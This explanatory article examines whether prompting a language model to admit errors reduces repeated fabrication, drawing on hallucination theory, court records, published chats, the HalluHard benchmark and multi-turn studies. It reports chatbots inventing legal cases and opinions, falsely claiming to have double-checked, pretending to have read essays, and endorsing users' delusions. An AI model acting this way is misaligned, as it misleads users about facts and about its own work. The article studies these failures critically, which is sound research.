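# Does self-correction prompting reduce repeated fabrication in language models?

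## What repeated fabrication is and how a prompt might reduce it

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, the reply is the model's continuation of the conversation so far, and it tends to be fluent whether or not it is true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" All three gave confident but wrong answers, one of them the name of an investment fund. No chatbot replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

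*Fabrication* is content that a model presents as fact without any basis in its sources or in the world, such as a nonexistent paper or a test the model never ran. Many studies call it hallucination, and some call it confabulation. An arithmetic mistake is a different kind of error.

*Repeated fabrication* is any fabrication that comes in a later turn or attempt after an earlier one. Typically, a user asks for sources, looks one up, finds that it does not exist and tells the model. The model apologises and supplies a replacement, which does not exist either. The apology is an *acknowledgement*, a statement by the model that an earlier output was wrong. Users and developers often try to elicit acknowledgements with instructions like "check your answer for mistakes" or "admit what you got wrong before you go on". *Self-correction prompting* is asking a model to check, criticise or revise its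 output, without changing the model itself. Whether the next reference is safer depends on what an apology can change, though a user who sees the model apologise and withdraw a false reference may well infer that it is.

### What an apology can change

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it to give helpful replies, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Both stages adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each word. Ordinary chat products don't change the weights when answering messages, so neither the user's complaint nor the model's apology alters the model that will produce the next reply. A company may later train a new version on old conversations, but that comes too late to help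 in the original conversation.

What does change from one reply to the next is the *context*, the text a model reads when it produces its next reply, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. Kalai and colleagues write the probability of a text as a product:

P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

A language model gives each token (often a piece of a word) a probability based on all the tokens before it. An apology can therefore influence later words only as part of the text that comes before them. This can happen within a single message. If a model writes "I apologise, that paper does not exist" and then names a substitute, the apology is already in its context when it names the new paper.

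Programmers see this arrangement directly. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service is "stateless" by default. It carries nothing over between requests, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation each time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the text the model learned from, and notes that each reply becomes part of a later input.

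The error also becomes part of the model's input. After a typical apology, the context contains the false reference, the user's complaint and the model's admission. The admission might make careful text more likely, but the false reference might make further fabrication more likely, because models err more when their context contains their own earlier errors. Researchers call this tendency *self-conditioning*. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which effect is stronger.

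An apology can also drop out of the context. When a conversation grows too long, some chat interfaces discard the oldest text, and others replace it with a summary that may omit the admission. *Thinking models*, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, can also lose that reasoning. In the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic removed the reasoning of earlier turns from what the model read next, so a doubt written only there would be gone one turn later. Some products carry text from one conversation into another. Anthropic's coding tool loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file of notes from previous sessions, including "mistakes to avoid". Such notes let a lesson outlast the conversation, but they reach the model as text in the context, just as an apology does.

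### Why a model guesses in the first place

An apology deals with one false item, but if something caused the model to invent that item, the cause is probably still there for the next request. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of this cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work with the PGGB example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It still guessed in three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn.

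Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can double as a sorter of true from false: take a candidate statement, look up its probability, and label it valid if the probability is above a cutoff. The paper proves that the model's output cannot be much better than this sorter. In symbols,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of false statements in what the model generates, and err_iiv is the sorter's error rate on a test made half of true statements and half of random false ones ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, a small quantity for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. Spelling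 follows patterns, so a good model sorts it almost perfectly and seldom misspells. Birthdays follow none. For facts of that kind the authors derive a simpler bound: if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

This account explains fabricated references less well, as Kalai and colleagues concede in the 2026 version. Few titles should appear only once, because researchers list their papers on web pages and in CVs, and cite one another's work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

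Fine-tuning should teach the model to hold back, but it only partly succeeds. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score the tests they use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so *abstention* (declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known) never scores higher than a guess. A model that signals its uncertainty correctly will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which the model with slightly higher accuracy also gave far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

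If guessing is partly a response to stakes, then stating different stakes in the prompt might reduce it. Kalai and colleagues propose adding to each question an instruction to answer only when more than *t* confident. Under the stated scoring, a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses t/(1−t) points (nine points at t = 0.9), and abstaining earns zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

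The 2026 version reports a test of this kind on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The test scored four models by right answers minus wrong ones, as a fraction of all questions, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. Stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. So a sentence in the context can shift how much a model guesses. But the models still guessed too much when the stated penalty for a mistake was three or nine points. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The test also used fresh questions, with no earlier error in the context.

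A prompt might reduce fabrication without teaching the model anything new, by getting it to use signals of its own uncertainty in its next answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), in reviewing explanations of hallucination, points to evidence that models have usable signals of this kind. On multiple-choice and true-or-false items, larger models' confidence matches their accuracy reasonably well.

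### Repeats, replacements and repairs

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, guesses 15 June, and hears from the user that this is wrong. It apologises and never mentions 15 June again. Its next guess has a 1 in 364 chance of being right, up from 1 in 365 for the first.

An *exact repeat* is the same false item appearing again later. A *new fabrication* is a different false item, often offered as a replacement for the first. A model can stop repeating a false item completely and still fabricate at almost the old rate, because it can produce new ones. An apology that names the false item should discourage exact repeats fairly directly, but it should do much less to prevent new fabrications, since countless other false items would fit the same gap.

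*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, suggests that invented references usually change when a request is repeated in a separate run. Of the citations that reappeared, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that did not. Exact repeats should be more common within a single conversation, where the model can copy the earlier reference. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, found that 3–20% of incorrect first-turn references came back in later turns.

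Invented answers often change between attempts, which makes them easier to catch. In the SimpleQA study, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The procedure reduced errors by withholding doubtful answers rather than correcting them.

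Finding an error and repairing it are separate tasks. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on that response, and a refinement that uses the feedback. It concludes that models could generally refine an answer when the feedback was reliable, but that producing reliable feedback on their own work was the bottleneck. The models in those studies are old by now, but the division still applies. Fabrications are harder to repair than some other errors because an invented paper may have no real counterpart to replace it. The only honest repair is then to say that no source is at hand.

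The survey makes an exception for answers that can be split into parts, each easier to check than the whole answer was to write, such as a list of politicians born in New York. A reading list can be split the same way, which is a reason for some optimism about checking references. However, a model checking from memory whether a paper exists must rely on the same weights that produced the title.

Much depends, then, on where the feedback comes from. In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model gets no outside information about whether or where it made an error. *External feedback* is outside information about an error, such as a search that finds no such paper, a failed software test, or a person's specific correction. An experimenter can give external feedback without realising it. If the experimenter asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, the question indicates that something is wrong.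 Asking it after every answer avoids this. Kamoi and colleagues criticise an early method called RCI on this ground. It used the answer key to decide when to stop correcting, so it could never turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Fine-tuning on human preferences makes models tend to agree with users. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes this tendency as a hazard for researchers who want criticism. If a model apologises after a user says "that paper is fake", it may therefore be reacting only to the objection, and it might have apologised just as readily for a real paper.

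### Five histories and one next question

If a model apologises and then fabricates again, the apology may still have helped, because the model might have fabricated even more without it. A fair test gives the same model the same next request after different conversation histories, and repeats this many times because the model's output varies from run to run. Five histories are enough to separate the influences described so far.

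| History | What the context holds before the next request |
|---|---|
| A | No earlier error: the earlier answer was correct |
| B | A fabrication, left without comment |
| C | The fabrication, followed by an acknowledgement |
| D | The fabrication, an acknowledgement, and evidence of what is false |
| E | The conversation with the fabrication deleted |

The effect of acknowledgement is then

P(fabrication in the next reply | C) − P(fabrication in the next reply | B)

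and a negative value means that acknowledging the error helped. "Fabrication" here covers exact repeats and new fabrications alike.

The difference B − A measures self-conditioning, the harm done by an uncorrected error in the context. If it is near zero, an apology has little harm to undo, though it could still bring the rate below that of A by making the model more cautious in general. D − C measures what evidence adds to an admission. If C hardly differs from B while D is well below both, the benefit comes from the evidence, and a prompt that elicits only an apology does little to help.

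History E represents the easy alternative of editing the conversation or starting a new one. It resembles A but serves a different purpose. In recorded conversations, errors are more common on obscure subjects, where a model fabricates more regardless of its context. Comparing conversations with and without an error therefore exaggerates the error's influence. E avoids this problem by keeping the subject and removing the error. If C produces less fabrication than B but more than E, the acknowledgement helps, but deleting the mistake helps more.

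Experimenters can write all five histories themselves, since Anthropic tells programmers that the earlier assistant messages in a request need not come from the model. This matters most for comparing C with B. When the model decides whether to admit an error, it may do so mainly where the error is obvious or the user insistent, and such conversations may differ from the rest in other ways. Writing the admission into a randomly chosen half of the histories removes this problem but creates a smaller one, because a scripted apology may not read like the model's own. History C also usually contains a user's challenge, so B needs a neutral exchange of similar length in the same place. Otherwise, the difference between them could reflect the challenge as well as the admission.

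The table does not include a comparison with a stronger first prompt. Kamoi and colleagues found that several reports of successful self-correction had started from needlessly weak first prompts. If putting "cite only papers you are sure exist" at the start of the conversation works as well as a confession halfway through, the benefit is not specific to confession.

### A worked example with invented numbers

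The figures in this example are invented. In 100 conversations, a model gives a false reference and then acknowledges the error (history C). It withdraws the reference in 90 of them, and in the other 10 it apologises in general terms but lets the reference stand. The user then asks for another source, and 60 of the next replies contain a new false reference. Another 100 conversations contain the same false reference without comment (history B) and end with the same request. Each reply gives at most one reference.

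| Next reply (invented data) | B | C | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 25 | 5 | −20 |
| New fabrication | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| Any fabrication | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Real reference | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Abstention | 10 | 23 | +13 |

Acknowledgement reduced how often the user received a false reference by only 5 percentage points, because new fabrications replaced most of the old ones. Counting withdrawals gives a success rate of 90%, and counting exact repeats shows a fall from 25 to 5. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often the user receives a false reference.

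The result can even reverse if we count only the replies that offer a reference. Of these, 70 of 90 (78%) are false in history B and 65 of 77 (84%) are false in history C, so a user who trusts any reference the model gives is slightly worse off after the apology. The total number of fabrications fell only because the model abstained more often, and it also gave fewer real references. A study that leaves out abstentions and correct answers cannot show whether a model became more accurate or only abstained more often.

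One hundred conversations for each history would also be too few to establish the five-point gap, because its standard error would be about 6.6 points and chance alone could easily produce it. An experimenter would need roughly 1,400 conversations for each history to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

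## Conversations in which a chatbot was told its sources were false

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were publishing real conversations of this kind. Robin Emsley, editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, recounts one in *ChatGPT* (Emsley, 2023). He was planning to use existing MRI scans to study how the brain changes during antipsychotic treatment, and he asked the chatbot which brain regions deserved attention. Its answer included the thalamus, which he had not expected, so he asked for supporting literature. He got five references, including papers attributed to established researchers in reputable journals.

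Emsley looked up the five references in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The first was a well-known study, but it did not focus on the thalamus. He could not find three of the other four by author, title or journal in PubMed or Google Scholar. When he searched by DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give to a paper, he found unrelated articles. He then asked ChatGPT about papers he knew well, including his own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong.

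Emsley next told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references. It apologised and supplied a "correct" one, which was also wrong, as was its third attempt. These replacements count as new fabrications rather than exact repeats, but Emsley calls them only "incorrect", which could mean either an invented paper or a real one with false details.

He then asked ChatGPT for an editorial, with references, about using ChatGPT in research. After several requests the reference list was still incomplete, and he asked why. ChatGPT apologised for leaving references out, without acknowledging any fabrication, and gave what it called the complete list. The first reference was inappropriate, and the fifth was another new fabrication, on a new subject.

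Emsley also cites a 2023 count of 115 references that ChatGPT produced for medical articles. Of these, 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and only 7% were both real and accurate. If each replacement was as likely to be flawed as a first attempt, the chance of two flawed ones in a row was 0.93 × 0.93, or about 86%. His experience is therefore roughly what we should expect if the apology did nothing, but it is also consistent with a modest benefit. If the apology had cut the share of flawed references from 93% to 70%, the chance of two flawed replacements would still have been about 49%.

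### An apology that withdrew nothing

In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT apologised but did not withdraw the false source. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He used ChatGPT to look for them, thinking it was a kind of search engine.

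In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), describes Schwartz's prompts to ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked it to argue the point, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the resulting document on 1 March 2023.

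Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. According to Schwartz's defence brief, *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and asked for copies of six of the cases. It produced text for all six.

At this stage, the chatbot repeated the six false cases under the same names and added invented opinions for them. The opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* starts with a claim over one man's death, then switches to another man, whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel lists four decisions cited in that opinion that do not exist and two more that do not exist as cited. At least one of these six citations, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, had already appeared in the March filing. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v.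 Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

At some point, Schwartz asked ChatGPT about the cases directly. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) transcribes the screenshots he gave the court. Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologised "for the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. Schwartz then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real too.

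These answers were exact repeats, since they reaffirmed the same false cases. The claim to have double-checked was a new fabrication because, as Willison points out, ChatGPT had no means of checking anything. The reply contains two apologies but no admission that an earlier statement was false, so it does not count as an acknowledgement. A researcher who counted apologies with a word search would misclassify this conversation.

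The exchange is also a weaker test than Emsley's. Avianca's lawyers and the court had told Schwartz that searches for the cases had failed. In the screenshots, he asks ChatGPT whether the cases are real but does not mention the failed searches, so they could not have influenced its answers.

We don't even know whether ChatGPT said the cases were real before or after it wrote the six opinions, because Schwartz gave conflicting accounts. In his affidavit of 25 May, he suggested that he had put these questions to ChatGPT before one or both of the court filings. In his declaration of 6 June, he said that he did so only after Castel had threatened sanctions in May. Castel took the conflict as evidence of bad faith and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm.

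### Comments on essays the model had not read

ChatGPT made much fuller admissions to the writer Amanda Guinzburg. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published screenshots of a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link in a letter to an agent. ChatGPT recommended essays and explained each choice. One reply puzzled her, so she asked whether it was really reading the essays, and it answered that it was reading "every word". Clegg (2025) retells the conversation in *AIer, AIer, pants on fire*.

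Guinzburg then pointed out quotations that were not in her essay. ChatGPT replied that it had "messed up" because it could not access the full piece and had made assumptions about the contents. Its next attempt was also completely wrong, and it then replied that it had not read the piece and had pretended otherwise. According to Clegg, the conversation continued in the same way. He adds that he does not know Guinzburg and cannot verify the screenshots.

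The second error was a new fabrication, because ChatGPT again made up comments on writing it did not have. The comments also implied again that it had read the work, which is closer to an exact repeat because ChatGPT had already written that it could not access the text.

This failure is more telling than Emsley's because ChatGPT seems to have identified the real cause in its first admission. In his June 2025 essay *LLMs*, the AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the model probably was not opening the links. He expected models that could open them, such as OpenAI's o3, to do better but still confabulate. If he is right, no admission could have helped ChatGPT describe the essays, since it would still have lacked the text. The model could have declined to comment, or Guinzburg could have pasted the essays into the conversation. Marcus also warns against treating the model's description of itself as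 "careless and dishonest" as insight, because he thinks it was predicting words that suited the conversation.

### A corrected brief that kept its errors

False citations can also survive a correction that doesn't involve a chatbot. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, June 2026) describes a sanctions order by Andrew Gordon, a federal judge in Nevada. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, were suing Nevada brothels on behalf of a plaintiff known as JD2. After losing a ruling, they filed a motion asking Gordon to reconsider it. The motion cited sources that did not exist, and their local lawyer, Guinasso, had used AI in his work.

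One of the defendants, Bistro, spelled out the errors in its response. JD2's lawyers did not withdraw the motion but dismissed the complaints as quibbling. Their reply brief contained misquotations of its own, which Bistro also reported. About a month later, the lawyers filed amended versions that were supposed to fix all the errors. According to the passages of the order that Masnick quotes, the amended motion cited one case, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address, and another, *Cross*, that does not exist. It cited both to support an important part of the argument, that under Nevada law a contract obtained by a threat is void from the start.

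Masnick's headline says that the corrected brief had "more fake cases", which suggests new fabrications. Gordon, however, seems to describe exact repeats, writing that the amended motion "still contains" the two errors and that they "remain uncorrected to this day". The misquotations in the reply brief were new errors, but the quoted passages do not show whether a model produced them.

Those passages also do not show that anyone asked a model to correct itself. They describe people refiling without adequate checks. Hirsch, one of the lawyers, admitted that she had drafted the amended filings. She told the court that NCOSE's attorneys had been asked to review the reply to Bistro's response but had not read the response itself. Gordon struck the filings and ordered NCOSE and Guinasso's firm to pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees. The case is good evidence that a document labelled "corrected"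 may still contain false citations, but not about self-correction prompting.

### Why failures fill the record

Emsley's and Guinzburg's conversations are the only ones in which a chatbot admitted an error and then fabricated more. These two cases are enough to refute the idea that a model can be trusted on its next answer once it has admitted an error. We can't use them to estimate how often that trust would be misplaced, because people publish the conversations that go wrong. Emsley wrote his editorial to warn others after what he called a "sobering experience", and Guinzburg compared hers to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a TV series about technology gone wrong.

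Court records have the same bias. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) describes Damien Charlotin's database of lawyers who presented AI-generated falsehoods in court. The database includes a case only if a legal decision has confirmed that the content was false. If a chatbot invents a precedent, withdraws it when the lawyer objects, and then finds a real one or admits that it knows of none, the lawyer files a sound brief and the conversation is not recorded in the database.

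A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can distort the picture. Let *r* be the share of acknowledgements that more fabrication follows, and suppose that users are *k* times as likely to publish those conversations as the ones that end well. The share of published conversations that show a repeated failure is then

kr / (kr + 1 − r)

If repeated failures are 50 times as likely to be published as successes (*k* = 50), a true failure rate of 5% would produce a repeated failure in about 72% of published conversations. A true rate of 50% would produce one in about 98%. A tenfold difference in the model's failure rate would therefore be hard to detect from a collection of screenshots.

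Chance also affects the outcome of each conversation. In May 2023, Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the fake *Varghese* case. The same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fabrication and sometimes an apology that it "couldn't find any information" about the case. If Schwartz had asked again, he might have received that warning. Some unpublished successes might also have failed on a second run.

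None of the records includes a matching conversation without an acknowledgement, so they cannot show whether it had any effect. Emsley might have received two bad replacements if he had asked for another reference without complaining.

A model that tends to agree with users may apologize even for something that never happened, as the title of AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* suggests. The blogger reproached ChatGPT for having urged a startup, a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as its chief executive. Researchers can learn how often an apology comes with a changed claim only by counting all the apologies, including those nobody took a screenshot of. Similarly, Fan and colleagues could measure how often false references return only because a benchmark also counts the conversations that go well.

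## HalluHard: false references over three turns of conversation

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up, so each conversation contains three answers. The tested model has the whole conversation in its context each time it answers. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

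An automated judge, built on GPT-5-mini, then picks out the claims that carry a citation. For each claim it searches the web, opens the cited source, including PDFs, and decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. The hallucination rate is

H = (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims) × 100%

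To limit costs, Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each answer in 100 conversations per subject, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. Coding answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, imports and functions that do not exist. It flags an answer if it finds even one, and H is the share of the 600 coding answers that it flags.

Two postgraduate students checked the judge's verdicts on about 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched the verdicts they agreed on 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively, on these two questions. In a second check, on 100 legal claims, one annotator agreed with the judge 94% of the time on references and 86% on content.

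The judge fails any claim that its source supports only in part, and it rejected a real physics article because the model had given the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A high rate on HalluHard therefore does not mean that most of the cited papers are invented. The judge also ignores statements of uncertainty, so a reply in which the model says it knows of no source is mostly left out of the count. H measures how often the claims a model makes are false, and gives little information about how often it abstains.

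### What web search changed

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with written reasoning turned on, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. The weakest model, GPT-5-nano, had a rate of 85.1% without search.

Search is a form of external feedback, and on the research questions it mostly removed false references. The table separates claims with a false reference from claims whose reference is correct but does not support them. The second group is the total minus the first.

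| Research questions | False reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search eliminated most of GPT-5.2-thinking's false references, but the model misdescribed correct ones about as often as before. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. Opus 4.5 misdescribed references less often, probably because it cited more encyclopedia pages, whose text it could read. A user who only confirms that a title exists will therefore miss the more common error, a misdescribed source. On coding, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search.

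HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, describes these two models with web search as the strongest configurations and puts both at about 30%, although the paper's average for GPT-5.2-thinking is 38.2%. Both models are about a year old. The more capable models in both the GPT and Claude families had lower rates, so today's models may well do better, but we can't tell from those figures by how much.

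### Rising rates in law, falling rates in code

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on legal, research and medical questions but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to self-conditioning and cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who report the same effect in an experiment. Fan and colleagues think rates fell in coding because those conversations start with a broad request, such as building a program, and narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which leaves less room for invented code.

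If questions become easier as a coding conversation goes on, they may become harder in a legal one, which weakens the case for self-conditioning in the other subjects. In legal conversations, the second model is instructed to ask a follow-up that is "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", and a specific question is more likely to concern something the tested model barely knows. The second model might even ask for details of a case that the tested model invented in its first answer. HalluHard doesn't include a comparison with a clean history, so it can't separate these influences from self-conditioning.

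False references that reappear in later turns are more direct evidence for self-conditioning. For seven models, Fan and colleagues counted the incorrect references in the first answers to the research questions and checked how many reappeared.

| Model | Share repeated | Repeated later | False references in first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.48% | 34 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 12.50% | 19 | 152 |
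| GPT-5-thinking | 9.42% | 21 | 223 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 6.34% | 21 | 331 |
| GPT-5 | 5.35% | 16 | 299 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.91% | 10 | 256 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.70% | 16 | 433 |

The percentages give the share of early errors that recur exactly, so a model that makes fewer errors can still have a higher percentage. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-thinking repeated similar numbers of false references, 16 and 19, but the share is more than twice as high for GPT-5.2-thinking because it started with about half as many. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated more references than any other model in absolute terms too. The gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 is small enough to be due to chance.

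The table does not give the share of *later* errors that are repeats. Suppose that GPT-5 produced 600 false references over its second and third answers (an invented figure) and that each of the 16 came back once. Repeats would then be under 3% of its later errors, so stopping every exact repeat might barely change H.

A repeated false reference also doesn't prove that the earlier error caused the later one. A follow-up question on the same subject calls for the same sources, so a model might cite the same false paper again even if its first answer were deleted. It would help to know how often correct references recur. If they recur as often as false ones, the models are simply reusing their sources, whether correct or not.

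HalluHard never tells the model that it was wrong. The second model's task is to write a natural, engaging question that builds on the discussion, and the judge's verdicts aren't used in the conversation. The study therefore provides a baseline for repeated fabrication without correction, close to history B in the earlier table, but it doesn't test whether an acknowledgement would lower the rate.

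Written reasoning, which gives a model room to check a claim before making it, reduced false references in some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. DeepSeek's reasoning version did no better overall than its ordinary one.

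In the other experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about obscure papers and artworks and about ones they had made up. The models guessed more often, and abstained less often, when the item was real. The researchers suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. This offers some hope for self-checking, because a model may recognise that a title is unfamiliar when asked about it directly. But the researchers invented these titles, and a title that the model made up itself may be more familiar to it.

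### The cost of earlier wrong attempts

HalluHard does not compare a long conversation with a fresh one that contains the same information. Laban and Hayashi (2025) made that comparison in an older study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one of them, a school arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, so a model that answers straight away has to make up the numbers.

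Splitting the instruction reduced performance by an average of 39% across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the researchers put the same pieces together in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency, as the models' best runs got only somewhat worse but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi trace this partly to models answering too early and then relying too heavily on those wrong attempts. The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

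They also tested a fix on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using four of the tasks. At the end of the split conversation, the user restated all the information in one message and the model tried again. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it got the same pieces in a fresh conversation. For GPT-4o-mini, the three scores were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Restating the information recovered about half of the loss. The remaining gap of 14 to 18 points came from keeping the earlier conversation in the context, even though the longer conversation gave the models more attempts.

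This is close to a comparison of histories B and E, and it favours starting again. But the long conversation adds the user's piecemeal messages as well as the model's wrong attempts, so we can't attribute all of the worse performance to self-conditioning. The errors were also mostly faulty code, database queries and sums, which a model can correct once it has the information, unlike many invented references.

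Later work disputes why the loss occurs. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability, and reports that a method aimed at that gap recovers much of the performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to behave in a split conversation as they would if they had received everything at once. Those models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance (*Found in Conversation*). Both results suggest that a model can be able to answer well and still fail to because of how the conversation has gone. However, Chen and colleagues improved performance by changing the models' weights, which a prompt can't do.

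### Self-influence in real chat logs

HalluHard's conversations last three turns, and real ones can run to thousands of messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many came to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had discovered a new scientific theory. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and the researchers then estimated how earlier messages predicted later ones. For the chatbot's messages, their average estimates amount to

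log-odds of endorsing a delusion = −2.57 + 5.68*u* + 1.25*c*

where *u* adds up the user's earlier delusional messages and *c* the chatbot's own, with older messages counting for less. The constant alone corresponds to a probability of about 7%. The user's messages have the larger effect at first, but it halves in 0.46 chatbot turns, compared with 2.52 turns for the chatbot's own messages. By these estimates, after two turns a delusional message from the user counts for less than half as much as one from the chatbot. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences in the model. On average it roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message.

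If the effect of a user's correction fades as quickly as that of a user's delusional message, the correction would change the next reply much more than later ones. This is only an analogy, because Mehta and colleagues did not measure corrections. Their estimates also show statistical dependence, not causation. A conversation that stays on one mystical theory will contain many delusional messages in a row, whether or not each one makes the next more likely. The participants are also unusual, since most came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

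Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would settle the question of cause, but that it would be unethical to manipulate what a chatbot tells people at risk of delusion. False references and wrong sums don't raise this problem, because a researcher can write them into a model's context without involving a user.

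## Experiments that plant errors in the conversation history

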